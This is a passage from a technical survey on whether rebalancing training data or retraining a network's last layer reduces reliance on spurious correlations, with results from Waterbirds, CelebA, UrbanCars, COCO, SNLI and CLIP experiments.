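The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune in the second stage. They tuned it by fitting the classifier on half of the validation set and testing it on the other half, then refitted the classifier on the whole set.

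DFR balances real examples by their group labels and uses the feature space only to fit the classifier. The debiasing autoencoder, by contrast, resamples images by their position in a latent space. Like DFR, NSF retrains the last layer, but it finds its groups from distances between features.

The balanced held-out sets are small. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced draw contains 532 images. CelebA has 182 blond men, so a draw contains 728. Both draws have far fewer images than features, so the classifier can easily overfit. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging over three draws also raised accuracy on CelebA, from about 85% with a single draw to 88.6%.

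The next table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Reused training data" means the balanced set came from the data already used to train the network. In the row below it, the first stage left out the rare groups, so only the last layer was trained on them.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| DFR, held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
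| DFR, reused training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR, rare groups left out of the first stage | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR on held-out data roughly matches group DRO, except on MultiNLI, and needs no group labels for the training set. But it fits its last layer to validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, these images include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does. Average accuracy also fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA and five on CivilComments.

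Reusing the training data to fit the last layer worked worse, probably because the network had partly memorised the rare examples. Their features then differ from those of new examples in the same group, so the last layer generalises poorly. When the first stage left out the rare groups, accuracy rose by eight points on both CelebA and CivilComments.

DFR's gain over ERM would be smaller against a well-tuned baseline like that of Idrissi and colleagues, but DFR makes such tuning less important. Across eight combinations of settings on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but retraining the last layer brought it to between 88.0% and 93.1% in all eight.

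Retraining more of the network did not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues reset and retrained the last block of layers on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. When they reset and retrained every layer, it fell to 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred images are enough to combine existing features but not to learn new ones.

### Using fewer group labels

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) replaces the group labels with the ERM model's own predictions. The method, AFR, withholds part of the training set from the first stage, then retrains the last layer on it with the loss of each example multiplied by a weight proportional to

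β_y · exp(−γ p)

where p is the probability that the ERM model gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ is a tuned constant. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of one in the same class with p = 0.99. In one four-group example with that value, the two rare groups received 15% and 31% of the total weight and the two common groups 23% and 31%. As the experiments of Jo and colleagues showed, this weighting copes badly with mislabelled examples.

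Selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, uses disagreement between models to choose held-out examples. More surprisingly, they also reported that retraining the last layer seemed to improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set had the same group imbalance as the training set, as long as the classes were balanced. They called this a "free lunch". Two later papers by overlapping teams give a less surprising explanation.

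### Class balancing that wears off

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of balancing classes while training a whole network: subsampling the larger class (which they call subsetting), oversampling the smaller one (upsampling), and weighting the loss (upweighting). They started from pretrained networks and trained them to nearly zero loss without early stopping.

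With oversampling and loss weighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes, and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues blame overfitting to the rare group within the smaller class. Over their 20 epochs on CelebA, oversampling would show the network each blond man about 67 times instead of 20. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to reduce the problem.

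Subsampling worked on CelebA, where the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. It keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It made results worse on Waterbirds, where the rare landbirds on water belong to the larger class. So whether Idrissi and colleagues' advice to avoid SUBY holds depends on which class contains the rare group.

As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues subsampled the larger class only partway, then oversampled the smaller one. On Waterbirds, subsampling to a 2:1 ratio first gave 81.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 79.9% for oversampling alone. A 3:1 ratio worked best on CivilComments (77.6%), while full subsampling remained best on CelebA (74.1%). On all three datasets, choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as using worst-group accuracy.

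The groups' features still differed after class balancing. Within each class, the smaller group's features nearly always varied more along their most variable direction than the larger group's did. On the three datasets with two classes, the class where this difference was greater also had the larger accuracy gap in eight of nine runs. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, the class with the greatest difference also had the largest gap in one of three runs, as chance would predict. The pattern may help explain why some groups remain harder to classify after class balancing, but it doesn't show that the extra variation causes the errors.

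### Testing the explanations

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out set is imbalanced. Their first hypothesis started from *neural collapse*, in which long training pulls the features of every training example towards the average of its class. Common groups dominate those averages, so the last layer would learn a biased boundary. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, so retraining on them might move the last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which some theory links to better worst-group accuracy.

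To test for neural collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The number approaches zero as the classes collapse. The exact calculation for Waterbirds needs about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the trace with random vectors, which needs about 2 megabytes.

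NC₁ dropped in the first few epochs on all four benchmarks, then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Neural collapse might occur with much longer training, but it can't explain results from networks trained for the usual time.

The experiments did not support the maximum-margin part of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution. A group's smallest held-out margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. These correlations come from only three random seeds, so the slow convergence is the stronger evidence.

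The second hypothesis was that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. To test it, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of the smaller group to the larger one within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two stages. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM baseline on the held-out examples too.

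Retraining the last layer gave a significant gain in accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and a worse-balanced set lowered accuracy. Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and about 0.75 on CelebA. Each correlation is based on only five ratios, and one on CelebA was as low as 0.35. But the experiment changes the balance directly, which makes it much stronger evidence than the correlations alone.

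On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite a finding that the best balance for this dataset gives the common groups more than an equal share, which supports the earlier suspicion that equal groups are a poor target here.

The balance hypothesis also held on the ordinary benchmarks. With no class balancing in either stage, retraining the last layer left worst-group accuracy unchanged, within the variation between runs, or lowered it. The "free lunch" then has two sources:

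- **A weakened baseline.** On CelebA and CivilComments, the first stage had used class-balanced oversampling, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse. Retraining the last layer repaired this damage.
- **A better-balanced held-out set.** On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, with its even split of backgrounds.

AFR fits the same explanation, since its weights move the held-out set towards equal groups without using group labels.

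One result still favours retraining. On CelebA, ERM with loss weighting did very badly, but class-balanced retraining of its last layer brought it back to the level of the best class-balanced ERM. The damage was apparently much greater in the last layer than in the features. Hill and colleagues do not explain why ERM learns both kinds of feature, or how better balance shifts the last layer from one to the other.

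### Features the network never learned

The last layer's only input is the features. Suppose they encode the background but nothing about the bird. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on land then have the same distribution of features, so the last layer classifies the same share of each as waterbirds. If it classifies 80% of the waterbirds on land correctly, it misclassifies 80% of the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, whatever the last layer's weights.

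Kirichenko and colleagues came close to this limit when they trained on Waterbirds without pretraining. The table shows the worst-group accuracy (%) after retraining the last layer on balanced held-out data.

| How the features were learned | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then ERM on the dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretraining only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| ERM on the dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

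On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The 4,795 training images were too few for a model to learn these features from scratch. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ERM on biased data can learn the useful features itself, but it has far more training images (162,770).

A perfect correlation can also prevent a network from learning a feature. Kirichenko and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph determined the label, and the digit was the spurious attribute. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the photographs alone. When the digit always matched, retraining worked about as well as it did for a network trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4% on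 cars and trucks (guessing would give 50%). Training on the joined images had therefore taught the network almost nothing more about vehicles than training on the digits alone.

The loss is less severe when the real feature is easier to learn. In a Colored MNIST task with five classes, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 91.6% when 95% of the training digits had their usual colour, 80.4% when 99.5% did, and 77.3% when all of them did. ERM reached 94.5% when colour and digit were uncorrelated. DFR can therefore work even when a combination is missing from the training set, but it still needs examples of that combination in the held-out set.

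Features can also be present but too weak for rebalancing the last layer to be enough. When shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape in 21.4% of images. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised that share to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

Sometimes a network computes a useful feature in an earlier layer and discards it before the last. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from every layer and fits the new classifier to them. The paper reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This method can recover a discarded feature, but it can't help if no layer computed the feature.

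The accuracy of the original classifier is a poor guide to which network has the best features. In the Waterbirds experiments with different settings, the network with the highest worst-group accuracy before retraining, 76.5%, reached 89.5% afterwards, while one that started at 73.5% reached 93.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, therefore save several versions of a network during training, fit a balanced last layer to each, and then choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They report an average of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best competing method with the same access to group labels. However, they took the competitors' figures from earlier papers with different protocols, and their method also changes how the network learns features, so the gain can't be credited to the selection rule alone.

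## When does a balanced dataset still produce a biased model?

Balancing Waterbirds by background makes the background useless on its own for predicting the bird, but it doesn't control other properties of the pictures. A model trained on the balanced data can still learn a different shortcut. It can also keep using the background if it becomes informative when combined with the rest of the input. Rebalancing sometimes makes these problems worse.

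### A watermark that nobody recorded

Suppose a dataset has 100 landbirds and 100 waterbirds, and 90 of each appear on the matching background. Some pictures also carry a photographer's watermark, which nobody has recorded.

| Group | Images | With a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 90 | 45 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 5 |
| Waterbird on water | 90 | 45 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 8 |

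The watermark appears on 50% of landbirds and 53% of waterbirds, a gap of 3 points. Giving the four groups equal weight raises the share of waterbirds on land from a tenth of their class to half. The watermark's frequency among waterbirds then rises to 65%, the average of 50% for those on water and 80% for those on land. Its frequency among landbirds stays at 50%, so the gap grows to 15 points.

In the original data, the background alone would classify 90% of the images correctly, and the watermark alone 51.5%. After balancing, the background is no better than guessing, while the watermark is right 57.5% of the time, so it is still a weak clue but now a better one than the background.

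Such accidents are likely in small groups. If half of all images of waterbirds on land had watermarks, a random sample of ten would have an 11% chance of containing at least eight watermarked images or at most two. With twenty such attributes, all unrelated, the chance that at least one is this lopsided is about 90%. Balancing then gives those ten images half of their class's weight.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

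A second shortcut can bias a model even if balancing the first doesn't change how often the second appears. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this problem. Each image shows a car, a background and an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). The background matches the car's type in 95% of training images, and so does the object. The two matches are independent within each class, so balancing the backgrounds would leave the object just as informative about the car's type.

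Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here, because it usually reflects only the images where both clues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual and when only the object is. They tested methods including SUBG, group DRO, DFR and Just Train Twice, and report that many of them reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other.

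They also found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Carton accuracy rose by 52 points for a network trained on images repainted in artistic styles, which discourages reliance on texture. This is weak evidence that one shortcut replaced another. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 12-point difference amounts to six images, and the style-trained network's overall accuracy fell by less than the standard network's (17.3 points compared with 26.7).

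*MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts but lists their interaction as an open question. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this interaction for a simple linear model. Each feature matches the label with some probability p, independently of the others within each class. Logistic regression then gives each feature a strength of log(p/(1 − p)), which counts towards the correct answer when the feature matches the label and against it otherwise.

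Suppose the bird's shape matches the label in 85% of images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. The strengths of these cues are 1.7, 2.9 and 2.2. The table gives the total strength for images with a typical bird shape. The model is correct when the total is positive.

| Test images | Original data | Backgrounds balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues match | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.0 | 3.9 |
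| Only the watermark misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both clues mislead | −3.4 | −0.5 |

The worst total improves, but the classifier now gets images wrong when only the watermark points to the wrong class. Before balancing, the background outweighed the watermark on those images. Alavi proves that, in this model, breaking the link between more shortcuts and the label never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on a particular group. Alavi removes shortcuts by editing images, but resampling to balance the backgrounds gives the same training distribution in this model because the features are independent within each class.

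The same pattern appeared in real networks. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds-style photographs and trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on them. Randomising the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

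Just Train Twice, which does resample, behaved similarly on UrbanCars. It raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the background gap, but the object gap widened to 16.4 points. Testing only for the background shortcut would have missed the wider object gap. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes more generally that such tests confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but don't show that it uses meaningful features.

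### Leakage through a model's predictions

A common concern with social attributes such as gender is that a model will exaggerate the associations in its training data. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured this on COCO, a set of images labelled with the objects they contain, and imSitu, a set labelled with the action a person is performing. Neither task requires the model to predict the person's gender.

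They measured how much gender information the labels and the model's predictions contain:

1. Train a small network, the *attacker*, to guess the person's gender from an image's true labels. Its accuracy is the *dataset leakage*. Men and women are equally common in this test, so 50% is chance.
2. Train another attacker on the model's predictions for the same task. Its accuracy is the *model leakage*.
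3. Flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model, and measure their leakage again. This shows how much an equally inaccurate model would reveal if its errors were random.
4. Subtract this adjusted dataset leakage from the model leakage. The difference is the *bias amplification*.

They then subsampled the images so that each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. All figures except the image counts are percentages or percentage points. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both missed and false labels.

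| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| Adjusted dataset leakage | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Model leakage | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Bias amplification | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing made the labels nearly useless for guessing gender, but the amplification stayed the same. Model leakage fell by seven points on COCO but by only two on imSitu, where the attacker could still guess gender correctly for three images out of four.

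Wang and colleagues attribute the bias of models trained on balanced datasets to unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking. Children often appear in cooking scenes, so the model learns to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women.

Another of their experiments supports part of this explanation. When they covered everyone in the original images with black boxes, amplification fell to 5.3 points on COCO and 10.1 on imSitu. About half of it remained when only the surroundings and the outline of the boxes were visible.

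The size of the amplification is less certain, because the attacker received raw numerical scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores can carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format. Part of the leakage was avoidable. When Wang and colleagues trained the network to hide gender from an attacker reading its internal features, amplification on the original COCO images fell to 4.6 points, and F1 fell by only 1.2.

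### Balancing the whole scene

If unlabelled surroundings are the problem, balancing them should reduce the bias further. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* tests this by generating a dataset in which each scene appears with both a man and a woman. The method masks the main person in a COCO image and uses a diffusion model to fill the gap with a new person. For each gender, it generates 30 versions and keeps the one that best matches the caption and the original objects and colours. Everything outside the mask, labelled or not, is then independent of gender.

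The experiments covered object classification, with 28,487 training images and 51 kinds of object, and caption writing. They used two measures of bias on real test images:

- **Ratio** is the number of predictions of the more frequently predicted gender divided by the number for the other, after masking the people in the images. It is 1 if the scene doesn't push the model towards either gender.
- **Leakage** is how much better an attacker can guess gender from the model's output than from the true labels or captions. Ideally it is 0.

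The table gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier and for ClipCap, a captioning model. Precision is mean average precision, in per cent.

| Training data | Classifier precision | Classifier ratio | Classifier leakage | Caption ratio | Caption leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Subsampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
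| Original and generated | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Generated only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Resampling reduced the classifier's bias on both measures but lowered its precision by four to eight points. Subsampling hardly changed leakage, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On ClipCap, both kinds of resampling increased leakage, so the captions revealed more about gender after balancing, but resampling lowered leakage on the other two captioning models.

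Training only on generated images nearly eliminated the classifier's gender ratio with almost no loss of precision. Mixing them with real images worked less well, apparently because the models learned to use generator artefacts as a clue to gender. Even with generated images alone, more than half of the classifier's leakage remained, so unequal surroundings can't explain all of it.

### Two causal graphs

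Balancing assumes that it can remove the link between label and attribute while leaving everything else as it was. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use causal graphs to show when that assumption holds. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. For Waterbirds, the graph could be:

bird pixels ← kind of bird ← hidden cause → kind of background → background pixels

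The hidden cause, such as habitat, links the bird to its background. With each example weighted by the independence weight from earlier, p(y) · p(a)/p(y, a), the kind of bird no longer predicts the kind of background. The background pixels depend only on the kind of background, so the best model for the balanced data uses only the bird.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits labelled low or high, with a strip of red or blue noise whose colour usually matched the label. On test images without that link, balancing the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. A classifier could recover the noise colour from the network's features 99.6% of the time before balancing, but only 48.6% of the time afterwards, which is about chance.

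The graph is different when the input causes the label. Readers rate a review as helpful because of what it says:

review's content → rating ← hidden cause → marker

The marker is an irrelevant feature of the text. The hidden cause might be the kind of product, which affects both the ratings and the marker. Content and marker are independent in the original data, but balancing makes them dependent.

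Suppose there are 400 reviews, and that detailed reviews are more often rated helpful:

| Reviews | Number | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, no marker | 100 | 10 |
| Detailed, no marker | 100 | 50 |
| Brief, marker | 100 | 50 |
| Detailed, marker | 100 | 90 |

Before balancing, half of the reviews are detailed, both among those with the marker and among those without it. Of the 200 reviews without the marker, 60 are helpful, and 50 of those 60 are detailed. Balancing gives these 60 reviews more weight, which raises the share of detailed reviews. Among reviews with the marker, balancing gives more weight to the 60 unhelpful ones, 50 of which are brief. After balancing, 60% of the reviews without the marker are detailed, compared with 40% of those with it.

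The marker also remains useful to a model. It no longer predicts the rating by itself, but among detailed reviews, 79% of those with the marker are helpful, compared with 70% of those without it. In the original data these figures were 90% and 50%, so balancing has weakened the shortcut without removing it. Even when the label and the attribute are independent across the whole dataset, they may still be related once the model knows the rest of the input.

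Schrouff and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews, using altered spellings of common words such as "the" as the marker. A model trained with only the ratings balanced had a worst-group accuracy of 9.2%, and balancing both rating and marker raised it to 39.9%. Average accuracy on data without the link between rating and marker was 58.3%, close to guessing, so the task was hard even without a shortcut.

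### Adding a regulariser

A natural response is to combine balancing with a *regulariser*, a penalty added to the training loss. Schrouff and colleagues tested one that penalises differences in the model's outputs between the two values of the attribute. In the example of the 400 reviews, this penalty works against balancing. A model that scored reviews only by detail would give those with and without the marker the same average score in the original data. In the balanced data, it would score reviews without the marker higher on average, since more of them are detailed. The penalty would then discourage the model from using detail, the feature it should use.

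The Amazon experiment was consistent with this. When they trained on the original data, a moderate or strong penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as the link between marker and rating varied in the test data. On balanced data, a moderate penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalties. They recommend the regulariser without balancing for this kind of task.

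For the digit tasks, they compared outputs only among examples with the same label. The effect again depended on the graph:

| How the data arise | Worst-group accuracy after balancing (%) | Effect of adding the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Label and attribute affect separate parts of the image | 83.6 | Little change |
| A second, unbalanced attribute is linked to both | 55.5 | Falls to chance level |
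| Label and attribute together determine one feature | 0.0 | Improves markedly |

The second row adds a green cross whose position is linked to both the label and the noise colour. Balancing the noise colour left the cross as a shortcut. The regulariser apparently made matters worse by pushing the network to rely on the cross alone.

In the last row, the noise had one colour when the label and the attribute were both 0, and another colour in the other three cases. Even if all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common, the first colour always occurs with label 0, and the second occurs with label 1 two thirds of the time. A model that used only the colour would be right on 75% of the balanced data. The regulariser helps because it discourages outputs that vary with the attribute among examples with the same label.

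In practice, the graph is often unknown. Training on a balanced sample of 4,096 CelebA images gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.4% for blond hair, up from 31.4% with the original data but still below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% without clearly reducing the difference in error rates between men and women. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another hidden attribute, because regularised training on the original data gave poor worst-group accuracy. This evidence is weak because that accuracy was 14.6% with a standard deviation of 17.2 points.

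### Edits that strengthen a correlation

People can also balance a text dataset by editing examples just enough to change their labels, so that everything they leave unchanged appears with both labels. For instance, "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love dogs", but not "I do love dogs". In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), Joshi and He examined such edits to SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind as MultiNLI.

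The edits balanced the unedited words but strengthened two known shortcuts. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) reports that the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word rose from 52% to 66%, probably because adding "not" is the easiest way to write a contradiction. Among pairs that shared over 90% of their words, the share in which the second sentence followed from the first rose from 66% to 77%. When Joshi and He varied the kinds of edit while holding the amount of data constant, more varied edits improved accuracy on MultiNLI.

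*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had earlier reported similarly modest results. Adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples.

Negation also differs from a bird's background because it affects a sentence's meaning. The word "not" doesn't determine the label by itself, but a model that ignored it would misread the sentence. Word overlap is similar. In experiments He describes, a language model's accuracy still depended on overlap after subsampling made overlap independent of the label. Sentence pairs with little overlap require the model to use different evidence, and balancing the labels among high-overlap pairs doesn't teach it to use that evidence.

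### The cost of balancing more attributes

If an unbalanced attribute causes the bias, one remedy is to label and balance it too. The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of attributes, but the number of groups doubles with each one. With a binary label and k binary attributes, there are

2^(k+1)

groups. One attribute gives 4 groups, two give 8 and ten give 2,048. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so ten attributes would leave 2.3 images per group on average, and twelve would create more groups than images.

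The rarest groups shrink quickly as more attributes correlate with the label, which leaves few examples for balancing. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class. The background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, so only 10 images in each class have neither matching. Subsampling all eight groups to that size would keep 80 of the 8,000 images. A third independent attribute of the same strength would leave an average of half an image in each of the rarest groups.

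Balancing each attribute separately requires far fewer examples, but it leaves combinations unbalanced. Suppose half the people in one class wear both a hat and glasses, and the other half wear neither. In the second class, half wear only a hat and half wear only glasses. Each attribute looks balanced because it appears on half the people in each class, but the two together determine the label. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* raises this concern about gender and sets of objects, such as a dog, a pizza and a couch in the same picture.

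Balancing every shortcut may not be necessary. In Alavi's linear model, every group is classified correctly if the true feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the bird's shape in the earlier example matched the label 97% of the time, its strength would be 3.5. That exceeds the watermark's 2.2, so balancing the background alone would be enough. But the remaining shortcuts must be weak. When Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to images of cats and dogs and randomised only four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on the groups in which only the other four could mislead the model.

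## Does rebalancing carry over to large pretrained models and reward models?

Most of the experiments so far fine-tuned a small network to choose between a few fixed classes. Rebalancing could work differently in larger models because they can train on billions of examples and may see each one only once or twice, and many have no fixed list of classes from which to form groups. Rebalancing has reduced bias in most of the larger models tested, but usually only partly.

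### Text from several sources

Hospitals can differ in how they write clinical notes and in how often those notes mention drug abuse. A classifier trained on notes from two hospitals can therefore use writing style as a clue to the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *provenance shift* for a later change in the sources' label frequencies.

They fine-tuned the language model BERT on six datasets. In three of them the spurious attribute is the source of the text, and in the other three it is a patient's sex, a mention of Black people, or whether a text is fiction. They subsampled each dataset so that the label was positive for 80% of the texts with one value of the attribute and 20% of the texts with the other, then reversed these proportions in the test data. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and did five final runs. The table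 gives average worst-group accuracy in per cent on the reversed data.

| Method | Three source datasets | Three attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57 | 38 |
| Subsampling | 65 | 62 |
| Oversampling | 64 | 56 |
| LISA (trains on mixtures of examples) | 62 | 60 |
| Last-layer retraining | 60 | 52 |
| Just Train Twice | 58 | 38 |
| Learning from Failure | 57 | 40 |
| Group DRO | 57 | 38 |

Subsampling was best or tied for best on five of the six datasets. The poor result for group DRO may come from how the toolkit applies it. Tan and colleagues' formula takes the highest loss over sources rather than over combinations of source and label. A model that predicted the label from the source alone would be wrong 20% of the time on both sources, so neither would stand out as having the higher loss.

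Balancing stopped the classifiers from favouring one source, but it did not make them better at telling apart positive and negative texts from the same source. Tan and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked positive examples above negative ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve. When they pooled both sources or both attribute values, subsampling raised this area from 0.69 to 0.76 on the source datasets and from 0.51 to 0.71 on the attribute datasets. When they scored each source or attribute value separately and averaged the results, the area hardly changed (0.74 to 0.73 on the source datasets, and 0.69 before and after on the attribute datasets).

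The experiments cover only binary labels, two attribute values and one direction of shift, and BERT is small by current standards.

### Balancing image–text data

CLIP models learn from images and their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify an image, the model compares the image's vector with those of candidate captions, so any phrase can serve as a class.

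Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained over 150 such models to test data balancing, with perceived gender as the sensitive attribute. They separate two kinds of bias:

- **Representation bias** is the gap between how often an attribute appears and how often it should. If men appear in 80% of the images and the target is 50%, the gap is 30 points.
- **Association bias** is the gap in a label's frequency between examples with the attribute and examples without it. If 2% of the images of men show pilots but only 0.5% of the others do, the gap is 1.5 points.

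Making men and women equally common in a dataset does not remove the association between gender and occupation. If 2% of the images of men show pilots, and we drop images of men at random until there are as many of men as of women, about 2% of the remaining images of men will still show pilots.

Their algorithm, M4 (multi-modal moment matching), gives each image–text pair a weight q between 0 and 1. Let s be 1 if the attribute is present and 0 otherwise, let π be its target share, and let y be 1 if the label is present and 0 otherwise. The weights should satisfy

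|mean of q · (s − π)| ≤ ε_R

|mean of q · (s − π) · y| ≤ ε_D

for every attribute and label, where ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The first condition limits representation bias, and the two together limit association bias. Suppose the data contain 800 male pilots and 200 female pilots, and π is 0.5. Unweighted, the sum behind the second condition is 800 × 0.5 − 200 × 0.5 = 300. A weight of 0.25 for each male pilot and 1 for each female pilot brings it to zero.

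M4 processes one example at a time, so it is practical for web-scale data. It then keeps each pair with probability q. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of the data, partly because M4 balances each label against each attribute separately. For two attributes and 100 occupations, this requires about 400 constraints instead of 2¹⁰² groups, though particular combinations can stay unbalanced.

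In the main experiments, each model trained on a billion pairs. Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias, while training on a larger amount of unbalanced data didn't help with either. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the link between gender and a list of related objects, such as computers and briefcases. They reasoned that even after pilots were balanced by gender, a model might still connect them with men through cockpits, which look like machines. These extra constraints lowered representation bias further but made association bias worse than balancing occupations alone. The researchers suggest that the constraints conflict when no set of weights can satisfy them all.

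### What later training undoes

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also switched between balanced and unbalanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended on which data came last, even if that data made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

A short final stage of training on balanced data can therefore correct a model's general preference for "man" over "woman", but unbalanced data at that stage can bring it back. Learned links between gender and occupation take longer to remove, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the start. Even their short final stage used 100 million pairs, which is large for fine-tuning and far more than the few hundred images that last-layer retraining needs on Waterbirds.

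Balancing also improved image classification on average but worsened retrieval, the task of matching images to captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute both effects to the removal of pictures of people, which are rare in most classification benchmarks but common in retrieval ones.

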